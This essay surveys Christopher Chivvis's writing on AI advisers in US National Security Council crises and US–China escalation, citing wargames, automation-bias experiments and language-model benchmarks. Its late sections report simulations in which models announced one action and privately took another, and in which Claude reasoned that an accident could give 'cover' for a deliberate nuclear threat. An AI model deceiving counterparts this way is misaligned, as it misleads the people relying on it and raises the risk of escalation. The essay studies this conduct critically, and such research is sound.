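# Christopher Chivvis on AI in National-Security Crises and US–China Risk

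## Who is Christopher Chivvis, and how does he think about American strategy?

Christopher S. Chivvis is an American foreign-policy scholar who directs the American Statecraft Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He was previously the US government's National Intelligence Officer for Europe. He studies alliances, Russia, military intervention and, increasingly, how the United States can coexist with a powerful China without going to war. Since 2024 he has also studied how using an AI system would change the decisions of a president's advisers during a crisis, and what the United States stands to gain or lose in its competition with China over AI.

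Chivvis came to AI from strategy, with no background in computing. His official Carnegie Endowment biography, *Christopher S. Chivvis*, lists nine areas of expertise, from Western Europe to the military, but not technology. China seems to have brought him to the subject. He opened *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast episode with the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, by predicting that historians would remember the 2020s for the emergence of AI and the shift to a more multipolar world with China at its center. He wanted to discuss where those two trends intersect.

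### From Paris to the National Intelligence Council

Chivvis described his career in the Carnegie Endowment's *New Scholar Spotlight* (2021), when he joined the organization. He taught in Paris as a young professor during the Iraq War, and because of it, America's role in the world kept coming up in his classes. There or soon after, he wrote *The Monetary Conservative*, a book about Jacques Rueff, a French economist and senior civil servant who favored America but thought it would be better off with limits on its power. Chivvis's own position is close to Rueff's. In two later books, *Toppling Qaddafi* and *The French War on Al Qa'ida in Africa*, he looked for more economical ways to use force than the United States had found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

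At the Defense Department he watched attempts to restart relations with Russia fail amid mutual suspicion and domestic intrigue. He then became deputy head of the international security program at RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for the US government. He says RAND taught him the value of deterrence and realism. He then spent about three years as a National Intelligence Officer, under Donald Trump and briefly under Joe Biden, and was unimpressed by both. Trump, he wrote, had "a bifurcated China strategy that no one really understood", and Biden's team struggled to set priorities. He also teaches international history and US foreign policy at Johns Hopkins University, where he earned his doctorate.

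In his intelligence post, Chivvis served on the National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts who work for the Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Each National Intelligence Officer covers a region or a subject. The officer's best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written judgment on a question such as whether Russia will attack a neighbor. The officer frames the question, collects evidence and drafts from the agencies, works through their disagreements and records any remaining dissent. Officers also brief policymakers before important meetings, but they do not recommend policy. The AI adviser that Chivvis later imagined would do part of this job and also propose courses of action.

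### American power and its limits

Chivvis thinks the United States has less power relative to other countries than it had in the two decades after the Cold War, and has not adjusted its ambitions to match. In *Strategic Change in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Chivvis, Kavanagh and colleagues (2024) call the old supremacy a luxury because it let Washington pursue a sweeping agenda without worrying much about how rivals would react. They want the country to choose its commitments more carefully and retreat from some of them, though not withdraw from the world, because otherwise the most important commitments will lack resources. They warn that, at worst, the present course could create the conditions for a global war.

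Much of their report is about why governments struggle to change direction, and its findings on crises bear on Chivvis's later writing about AI. The researchers looked at thirty attempts at strategic change and studied five closely. In 1950 officials from the State Department and the Pentagon drafted NSC-68, a paper that called for a large military buildup against the Soviet Union. President Truman shelved it, partly because it had no cost estimates. Then North Korea invaded South Korea, and the paper became policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials who had wanted for years to use American power more aggressively got their chance for a war in Iraq, although Saddam Hussein had no link to al-Qaeda. In both cases the plan existed before the crisis. The researchers conclude that crises since the Second World War have mostly created an urge to "do something", usually something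 larger, and that arguments for restraint have received little attention.

Four of the five cases are changes that went through. The exception is Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to withdraw US troops from South Korea, which had no crisis to help it. So the study is better evidence of how a crisis helps a plan get adopted than of how often leaders stay calm in a crisis and don't change course.

Chivvis applies the same discipline to allies. *Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rates seven treaty allies on eight kinds of help that Washington wants in its competition with China, among them chip supplies, critical minerals, military bases and influence in international institutions. Japan is rated very important in seven of the eight and brings little risk of entanglement, the researchers' term for being dragged into an unwanted war. The Philippines offers little beyond its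 useful location near Taiwan, and its disputes in the South China Sea could pull the United States into a fight there. Chivvis and his co-authors think the past is a poor guide to this risk, though skeptics say recent history contains only a handful of cases. They expect adversaries to test American power more often as it declines, and think Washington may take bigger risks to prove that its promises still hold. Even a small chance of war with China matters a great deal to them because the war would do so much damage. They concede that their ratings are subjective.

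In *How U.S. Forces Should Leave Europe* (*Foreign Affairs*, July 2025), Chivvis proposed cutting the roughly 80,000 US troops on the continent by about half. The forces sent after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would leave first, by the end of 2026, followed by more ground and air units by January 2029. Most of the navy would stay, along with the nuclear deterrent, key intelligence aircraft and two army brigades. He reasons that Americans at home face a threat from Russian missiles and cyber operations, while Russian tanks are a danger to Europeans, who can afford to stop them. The European Union's members have 1.3 million soldiers to Russia's 1.1 million, and Russia cannot seriously contemplate attacking a NATO country while its army is busy in Ukraine.

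The plan depends on European governments filling the gaps on time. Chivvis admits that they might not, but he calls the risk "very low". Many people who know the subject disagree. The Bulwark's *Withdrawing from Europe Would Be a Strategic Blunder*, a reply to the article, calls him "a rightfully respected scholar" but rejects his conclusion.

The danger Chivvis cares about most is war between the United States and China. In his introduction to *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (2024), a Carnegie volume that he led, he wrote that hostility between the two countries had made war thinkable and perhaps even likely within a decade. He hopes for a coexistence with China roughly like the détente of the 1970s, when Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger steadied relations with the Soviet Union without ending the rivalry.

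### The president's table

Decisions about such a war would go through the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and senior officials deliberate on foreign and military policy. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe its members as the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. This simplifies the council's makeup. The president chairs it, the vice president and the secretaries of energy and the treasury are also members by law, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Director of National Intelligence attend as advisers. The council takes no binding votes; it advises the president, who makes the decision.

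"The NSC" also means the White House staff who serve the council under the national security adviser. A question usually starts with working groups drawn from the departments, moves up to the department heads' deputies, then to the heads themselves, and reaches the president if it is serious enough or if nobody below can settle it. In a crisis, these steps can take just hours.

Some presidents want the staff to coordinate the departments. Chivvis and colleagues point out that a staff used this way tends to send the president ideas close to what the departments already do. Other presidents want the staff to drive policy. It can then push for bigger changes, but it has no direct authority over officials who answer to their own secretaries, and the extra work leaves it less time for strategic analysis.

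All this assumes that the president uses the council to deliberate, because an AI system can't improve or spoil deliberations that don't happen. In *Trump's National Security Decisionmaking Is Broken*, Kurtzer and Miller (2026) describe the process as broken in the year of the Iran war. Miller is a colleague of Chivvis's in the American Statecraft Program.

### Crisis stability, escalation and arms control

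Chivvis and Kavanagh also use some terms from the study of nuclear rivalry. A confrontation has *crisis stability* when neither side has a strong incentive to start or widen a war, or is likely to do so by mistake. Suppose two countries each keep their missiles where the other could destroy them in a surprise attack. Whichever country waits may lose its missiles, so both have a reason to shoot first, even if both would prefer peace. If they put the missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find, waiting becomes much safer.

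Good hardware does not remove the danger of mistakes. *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a conflict grows more violent though neither side intended it. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 as a signal to surface. The crew had no contact with Moscow and could not be sure that war had not begun. They also had a nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know about. According to some of the crew, the captain considered firing it before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Accounts differ on how close he came to firing.

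The following year Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", so that leaders could explain themselves quickly. It was a modest piece of *arms control*, which means agreed limits or rules on military capabilities, usually with some way to check compliance. The hotline made a misreading less likely without limiting warheads, which is what people usually associate with arms control. Chivvis and Kavanagh's call for AI rules "akin to an arms control regime" is closer to the hotline, since they want shared norms that would reduce uncertainty about how each side uses the technology.

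### What he has written about AI

AI is nearly absent from the work Chivvis is best known for. It plays no part in the main argument of *Strategic Change in U.S. Foreign Policy*, although he and Jennifer Kavanagh published that report about five weeks after their article on AI in a crisis. His *Foreign Affairs* essay on Europe does not mention AI either; the closest he comes is a remark that Europe could build up its drone forces. *Legacy or Liability?* does discuss AI, but as a technology to guard, fund or build. Chivvis and his colleagues write that few experts would let China gain the upper hand in AI. They note French investment in Chinese AI companies and South Korean interest in Chinese AI startups, and they list military uses of AI among the fields in which Britain and the United States cooperate. Their overview of the allies does not discuss how AI might affect a decision to go to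 war.

His largest project of 2026 follows the same pattern. The Carnegie Endowment names him as editor of "The Future of American Power", a series of papers on what the United States can do with the power it has. The series description does not mention AI. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, Acton and Panda (2026) expect the US arsenal to lose some of its power, above all its power to make promises to allies believable. In *The Risks to American Network Power*, Drezner counts "technological stacks", the layers of hardware and software that digital services run on, among the networks that give Washington leverage. These are the contributors' arguments, and Chivvis does not necessarily share them.

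The same caution applies to his program's publications. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the program published a sharp commentary on AI diplomacy by Jeffrey Prescott, a senior fellow there. Prescott (2026) writes in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that history may judge the summit a fatal blunder. Chivvis may well agree, but he has not said so under his own name.

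Chivvis's own work on AI consists of a podcast, a chapter in the coexistence volume, a short video, and an article written with Kavanagh. In the podcast, released on November 21, 2025, he mostly asks the questions and Kahl mostly answers, so readers need to distinguish Kahl's opinions from his. In his chapter, published on October 17, 2024, he lists norms for AI, along with climate and global health, among the matters on which Washington and Beijing might, at best, cooperate by the mid-2030s. He presented the video, *Is AI the Future of National Security?*, on July 25, 2024, and it refers viewers to the earlier article with Kavanagh.

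That article, dated June 17, 2024, contains most of what he has argued about AI and crises. It is about two thousand words long. He wrote it with Kavanagh, and nothing shows which ideas were his. It draws mainly on one workshop, in which experts discussed a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan.

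## How would an AI adviser change the way a president's team decides in a crisis?

Chivvis and Kavanagh imagine a National Security Council meeting in which an advanced AI system serves as an adviser. It sifts intelligence, proposes courses of action and estimates where each might lead, but the people in the meeting still decide. They conclude that the system could slow the team's decisions as well as speed them up, could reduce groupthink or make it worse, and would strengthen whichever department owned it.

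### The Taiwan exercise

For their workshop on a blockade of Taiwan, Chivvis and Kavanagh brought together experts on technology and the region. They gave the group a hypothetical AI adviser and added complications, including a fake video and intelligence that China had let a machine take over some of its decisions.

The article gives few details about the method and omits the number of experts, their names, how long they talked and what the organizers told them about the assistant. No second group faced the same blockade without AI. The Carnegie Endowment calls the exercise a "simulation" on its page for Chivvis's video, but the article describes something closer to a structured discussion.

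A discussion like this is good for finding problems that planners have missed, and Chivvis and Kavanagh write that some of their conclusions surprised them. It cannot show how often a problem would arise, or whether AI caused it, since a team without AI might have hesitated just as long. The experts in the workshop did question the assistant before they would rely on it. But the workshop did not test the article's claims that an intelligence analyst might fall silent in front of the machine and that the Pentagon would gain influence. Both are plausible conjectures by Chivvis and Kavanagh.

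A wargame at George Mason University in December 2023 compared two versions of the NSC's Deputies Committee, one made up of people and one in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played every member (Jaffer and Jones, *Artificial Instinct*, 2024). Both faced the same crisis, which began when an American destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces blocked the ships sent to help it. The game doesn't quite answer Chivvis's question, because his adviser would work alongside people. To measure its effect, someone would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without the adviser. Jaffer and Jones suggest that future games use AI as an aid to human players.

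### Speed

Supporters of military AI usually argue that it saves time. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said that AI "can help accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions" and raise their "quality and accuracy". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on how to test language models for military use, reports a similar argument from supporters, that AI lets leaders analyze more information and cope with "the speeds of modern security issues". Lorber (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, describes a later Pentagon doctrine that goes further, making AI a foundation of the chain of command, intelligence work and planning, where it used to be an optional tool.

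Chivvis and Kavanagh accept that a machine could sift reports faster than people and spot patterns that analysts miss. But it would also produce its own summaries, forecasts and options, which somebody would have to check. When the experts in the workshop were offered an assistant, they asked how it worked and wanted to know why it recommended a course of action before trusting it. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room, so it gave them one more source of advice to consider.

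How long this would take depends a lot on how well officials know the system. The workshop's experts were using the assistant for the first time, and some of them worked on technology, so they were unusually likely to ask how it worked. Officials who had used the same system every week for a year might skip most of those questions. They would then get the speed that Hicks promised, but partly by dropping the checks that slowed the workshop down. Officials can avoid this by having the system checked beforehand, as armies do with radar, so that nobody has to ask during a crisis whether it works.

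Hicks was also talking about commanders, and the best evidence for her claim comes from targeting. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reporting that the Maven system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the war with Iran. But targeting staffs do similar work thousands of times, while a president would face a blockade of Taiwan once. Sorting intelligence faster would shorten only part of the president's job, because much of the difficulty would lie in deciding what the United States was willing to risk.

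A rival's AI could slow the team even if the White House had none. In the workshop's fake video, Chinese security forces arrest Taiwan's president. Beijing might release something like it to suggest that the fight is already over. Officials in Washington know that China has advanced AI, so they could neither believe nor dismiss the video on sight. They would have to reach Taipei and compare the video with other intelligence, and they would need to verify even a live appearance by the Taiwanese president. Meanwhile, voters who had seen the video would want action, and members of Congress would press the White House for a tougher response. Even if the agencies proved a day later that the video was fake, voters might stay angry, and the president might have less room to compromise.

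Chivvis and Kavanagh treat the video mainly as a cause of delay. It could just as easily cause a hasty decision, because checking it takes time while public anger reduces the time a president has. Chivvis found in his own historical research that crises create an urge to "do something", which is a reason to worry about haste.

In their view, delay is not always bad. A slow team may lose the initiative and spend the crisis reacting to China's moves, but it may also use the extra hours to question its own assumptions.

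### Groupthink

Groupthink is a group's tendency to converge on one view and stop testing alternatives. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI adviser could counter it by raising options nobody has mentioned, or by attacking the team's favorite plan as an enemy would, which planners call red teaming. A wider list of options might also weaken anchoring, which is fixing on whatever was proposed first, and recency bias, which is giving too much weight to whatever one heard last.

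The George Mason game supports the hopeful version. GPT-4 recommended plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to answer Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 left some direct questions unanswered, and it largely kept its initial priorities while the people moved on to longer-term concerns as the crisis developed. This is a form of anchoring, which an AI adviser is meant to correct. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the systems of 2026 may not have this flaw.

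The same adviser could also go unchallenged. One expert in the workshop compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If the team thinks the machine is all-knowing, an analyst with good evidence against its recommendation might keep quiet, especially when time is short, and the group would settle on the machine's answer. Some colleagues did challenge Kissinger, including James Schlesinger, the defense secretary who opposed him on arms control. But they knew his ambitions and habits of mind, and could guess why he favored a policy. An official would find it harder to guess why a machine recommended one.

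*Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI and deterrence from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that human decisionmaking will remain central to crisis management. Chivvis and Kavanagh agree that leaders would be reluctant to hand over the final choice to AI. But they doubt that keeping the final choice is enough to keep humans in control, because a person who merely approves the machine's plan is only formally in charge.

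### Do people defer to machines?

The Kissinger scenario depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. Researchers have also found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then offered its own identification, and the participant could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had already gone through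 extensive testing, and whether it was right.

They estimate that people least familiar with AI switched answers 19 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate rose with familiarity to a peak of 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. They interpret this to mean that people who know a little about AI think they understand it and trust it too much. The percentages include switches to both right and wrong answers, so only some of this reliance on AI was a mistake.

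Future officers seem harder to mislead. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice by eye, and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. When the researchers counted only the easier rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

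The cadets also cared how well the adviser had been tested, a question close to the one the Carnegie experts asked. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The extent of testing made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts every round in which someone kept their first answer after correct advice. Judging by the totals, these seem to include rounds in which the first answer was already right.

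Better evidence of aversion to AI advice comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article on two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting adviser. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, they tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. They were less averse to the advice and weighed it more thoughtfully when the system explained its recommendations. This suggests that the workshop's experts were right to ask for reasons, even if it slowed them down.

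More senior officers also put conditions on their trust. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate how much they trusted imaginary AI systems (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). On a scale from zero to one, their trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Greater precision and outside regulation raised their trust, but whether China or Russia had the same technology made no difference. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one officer wrote. Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about a new technology that the Army used in a large war, and they rated their trust without making any decisions.

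The results suggest that soldiers are less likely to defer blindly to AI than Chivvis and Kavanagh feared. The experiments are weaker evidence about a president's team. Participants in the aircraft tests judged alone, so the tests could not show groupthink or the influence of a superior who had already praised the machine. A label on an aircraft is also easier to doubt than a fluent, well-argued plan for breaking a blockade.

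### Training and its limits

Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend that officials practice using the adviser before a crisis, so that they know what it does well and where it fails, and can use it quickly when time is short. Officials would also benefit from learning about the systems that adversaries use. Chivvis and Kavanagh think experience and training could decide whether AI helps or harms, and they note that the Biden administration's draft guidance of November 2023 recognized this need.

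Horowitz and Kahn found that people with some familiarity with AI, but not much, relied on it most. A half-day briefing might therefore turn an ignorant official into an overconfident one, a danger that Chivvis and Kavanagh do not discuss.

West Point is a more encouraging case, since it teaches all its cadets about AI. But the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, and they took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues admit they cannot prove that training explains the gap. Once they accounted for whether someone was a cadet, knowledge and experience of AI made no measurable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. Something about West Point or its cadets seems to matter, but it may not be the AI lessons.

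Cadets also have four years to learn, while presidents and cabinet secretaries have little time for rehearsals, and many leave office when an administration ends. The AI systems change even faster, so an official may have practiced on a version that no longer exists. In November 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*, the Pentagon made AI a basic part of what its cybersecurity workers must learn, but that requirement doesn't cover the people who would sit with the president during a blockade.

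### Who owns the adviser?

Chivvis and Kavanagh base their argument about bureaucratic power on the fact that an AI system reflects the data and assumptions its developers choose. A department that builds an adviser will probably build in some of its own outlook, even without meaning to. If the NSC relies on that adviser, the department influences the decision both through its secretary and through a system that may look neutral. During a blockade, for example, a Pentagon system might describe the naval options in detail and the diplomatic ones briefly. Rich departments can build better systems than poor ones, so Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the Pentagon to gain power at the expense of the State Department.

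They were right about Pentagon spending on AI. *Human Judgment is the Artificial Intelligence Edge*, published by Defense Opinion, puts the Pentagon's request at $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, and at close to $30 billion for AI technology and infrastructure in 2027. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its three million personnel can use commercial AI models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok on August 31, 2026, when the portal already offered Google's Gemini.

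People took to GenAI.mil quickly. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million used generative AI almost every day. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used such tools. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, gives a higher figure. These figures are evidence that the tools have spread widely, but not that anyone makes better decisions with them, which was the other half of Hicks's claim.

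Most of this is still a long way from the adviser that Chivvis and Kavanagh imagined. GenAI.mil began as a tool for back-office work, and the military version of ChatGPT is available for sensitive but unclassified information, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. A crisis team works mostly with classified information. But Mazol said that the Pentagon would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. Staff officers could then use them to draft the papers that their bosses take to the White House. An AI adviser might shape the president's options well before anyone consults it in a crisis meeting, and the officials reading those papers might not know which parts to question.

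The two authors assumed that a department would develop its own system. Mazol said that the Pentagon used to rely on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, but has now moved to commercial ones. The companies that train these models decide many of the assumptions built into them, while the Pentagon controls its own networks and classified data. This weakens the prediction a little, because the State Department can buy from the same companies. The Pentagon would still have more data, more practiced users and more money for computing, although even it is running short of computing capacity. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that "AI is getting put into everything" and that this scared him.

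## How could AI make a crisis escalate, and who should decide on the use of force?

Chivvis and Kavanagh describe risks from China's use of AI as well as from an AI adviser in Washington. They argue that if American officials believed a machine was making some of Beijing's decisions, those officials would struggle to tell a deliberate attack from a malfunction. The officials would probably assume it was deliberate, and might retaliate even though neither government wanted a war.

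### From a malfunction to a war

In the workshop's Taiwan blockade scenario, the experts had intelligence that China had put an AI system deep into its decisionmaking and taken people out of the process. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that Beijing might do this openly as a form of hands-tying, making a threat credible by giving up the freedom to back down. The usual illustration is a game of chicken where one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other watches. If China announced that its patrol boats would fire automatically on any ship that crossed a line, Washington could no longer hope that a Chinese leader would lose his nerve.

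Some evidence suggests this could work. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, found that nuclear threats may become more credible when an automated system backs them, because people then have less control. The closest historical case is Dead Hand, which War on the Rocks describes as a semi-autonomous Soviet launch system. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official, so a person would still make the final decision.

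Kahl told Chivvis that the Chinese Communist Party is "obsessed with control". If so, it is unlikely to let software decide whether to fight the United States. But it might well automate a patrol boat, and that would be enough to cause trouble.

Suppose an unmanned Chinese boat fires on an American destroyer near the blockade line and kills six sailors. The cause is a software fault, but Washington knows only that the boat fired and that China has automated some of its patrols. The attack would look the same on American radar whether an officer ordered it, the software followed its instructions, or the software failed.

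The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* that people see others' actions as more centralized, coordinated and intentional than they are. Chivvis and Kavanagh use his argument to predict what officials would conclude, and they think overconfidence in AI could strengthen this tendency. Officials who believe that AI systems rarely fail would assume that the boat did what Beijing designed it to do.

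People can mistake an accident for an attack even when AI is not involved. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government apologized and blamed outdated maps, but Beijing rejected the explanation, and many Chinese found it hard to believe that such an advanced military could make so basic an error. Still, China did not respond with force.

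Communication would also be difficult in the patrol boat case. Chinese officials might call to say that the shooting was an accident, but American officials would wonder whether the people on the phone controlled the boats. If a second boat approached an American ship an hour later, the explanation would look like a lie. American signals could fail too. If a destroyer captain pulled back a few miles to show restraint, a Chinese officer would probably understand, but a program might record only a change of position. If the president then ordered a strike on the patrol boats, and the remaining boats were programmed to return fire, the fighting could spread before anyone in Beijing had decided to continue it.

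Either government could stop this escalation. China could require an officer to approve every shot, which might prevent the misfire and would at least give Washington someone to ask about it. After the shooting, Beijing could recall every boat of the same type, which would be more convincing than an apology because it would weaken the blockade. The United States could hold back until it had examined the evidence. CSIS expects information about AI capabilities to influence how states manage escalation, so telling each other in advance which patrols were automated might also help.

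Chivvis and Kavanagh's argument about speed gives another reason to think a malfunction might not lead to escalation. They say that uncertainty about an adversary's AI would slow American decisions. A slower response leaves time to discover a malfunction. They do not explain when uncertainty would make officials hesitate and when it would make them strike. They also do not discuss the opposite mistake, dismissing a deliberate attack as a glitch. A government that expected this mistake could attack and then blame its software.

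### Retaliation for an accident

Chivvis and Kavanagh write that an experiment "found just this" tendency to escalate. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. In one comparison, the experts thought an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved.

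The article reports this result correctly but overstates what it shows. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry about officials who mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act, but the experts in the survey were judging an accident, so their answers don't show that AI makes people see intentions that aren't there. The answers suggest instead that proving the shooting was an accident might not calm Washington. Perhaps the experts thought it reckless to field such a weapon at all. If American officials felt the same way about the patrol boat, Beijing would have a reason to hide the software fault and falsely blame a nervous sailor.

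Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found, in a result the article leaves out, that experts were less likely to take military action when AI rather than people had analyzed the intelligence. The experts were therefore more cautious when their own side used AI, although retaliation seemed more deserved to them when the rival used it. Both effects could occur in the same crisis, and nobody knows which would matter more to a president.

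Christopher Whyte, a security scholar at Virginia Commonwealth University, also found that participants were cautious in two large simulations. According to the VCU Wilder School, the military and policy professionals taking part had no AI, an AI system that supported their decisions, or one with authority to decide. When AI was in charge, they hesitated and wanted more intelligence. This is closer to the wariness of the workshop's experts than to a rush to retaliate.

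### Language models in simulated crises

An adviser built on a language model might have leanings. To measure such leanings, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They swapped the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The researchers stress that such questions often have no objectively correct answer, so they measured preferences rather than accuracy.

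According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, every model was also more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China. If American officials consulted such a model during a blockade, it might suggest a forceful move and predict a mild Chinese reply. The benchmark tested only the models' advice, so the part about predicting China's reply is a guess.

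Chupilkin (2025) looked at what makes models favor military intervention. High domestic support and a high chance of success had the largest effects. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation mattered about half as much. A model that treats public support as a strong reason to intervene would add to the pressure a fake video like the one in the workshop could create.

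The most dramatic results come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced a planned action and then privately chose one, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

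| Model | Threatened or signaled nuclear use | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

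Payne's simulation also included something close to the malfunction Chivvis and Kavanagh describe. It sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the model that had made the choice knew this was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents. Claude reasoned that one of its accidents might provide "cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the opponent would think both were planned.

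Some reporting made the results sound worse than they were. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opened with the claim that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. Payne's figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.

The design of the games probably encouraged aggression. Each game had a winner, and some scenarios included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or that the regime might fall. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne admits that the deadlines came with different stories, so he cannot fully separate their effects.

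Payne also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* states the basic objection to Payne's study in its title, and attributes the attention the study received to a story that films have told since 1957. A model choosing from a list is very unlike a government. A president has advisers who disagree, allies to consult and generals who may object to an order, and none of Payne's simulated leaders had to live with the consequences. The games are therefore poor evidence about whether the United States or China would use nuclear weapons, but they are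 more useful as a test of AI advisers. If mentioning a deadline can turn cautious advice into a recommendation for a nuclear strike, officials should know that before a crisis begins, because almost every question during one will come with a deadline.

### Nuclear weapons

Chivvis and Kavanagh do not mention nuclear weapons in their article. Chivvis discusses them at length in his chapter of the coexistence volume he wrote with colleagues, but does not connect them to AI.

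Chivvis starts from China's plan to have 1,500 operational warheads by 2035. He thinks this is bad for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it could make Taiwan harder to protect if Beijing concludes that a larger arsenal gives it more freedom to fight a conventional war. But he also thinks a much larger force should make China more confident that enough warheads would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. The United States and China would then both know they were vulnerable to each other, and he expects that Beijing would see more to gain from arms talks.

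Chivvis's model is the Soviet Union, which found it easier to negotiate with Nixon once it had caught up in nuclear weapons. Talks between the US and China could limit the number of weapons, or deal with communication and ways out of a crisis. He adds that both countries may want to slow the arms race to save money. Critics could reply that parity also gives China less need to make concessions, and that the superpowers kept building weapons throughout the détente he admires.

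The argument depends on the United States not radically changing its own nuclear forces or the conventional forces that could threaten China's, an assumption Chivvis states in passing. AI might undermine this assumption. If it helped American analysts find Chinese mobile missile launchers and submarines, Beijing could have 1,500 warheads and still fear a surprise attack. Chivvis has not drawn this inference from his argument himself. In the podcast he went only as far as calling the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear launches a step in the right direction.

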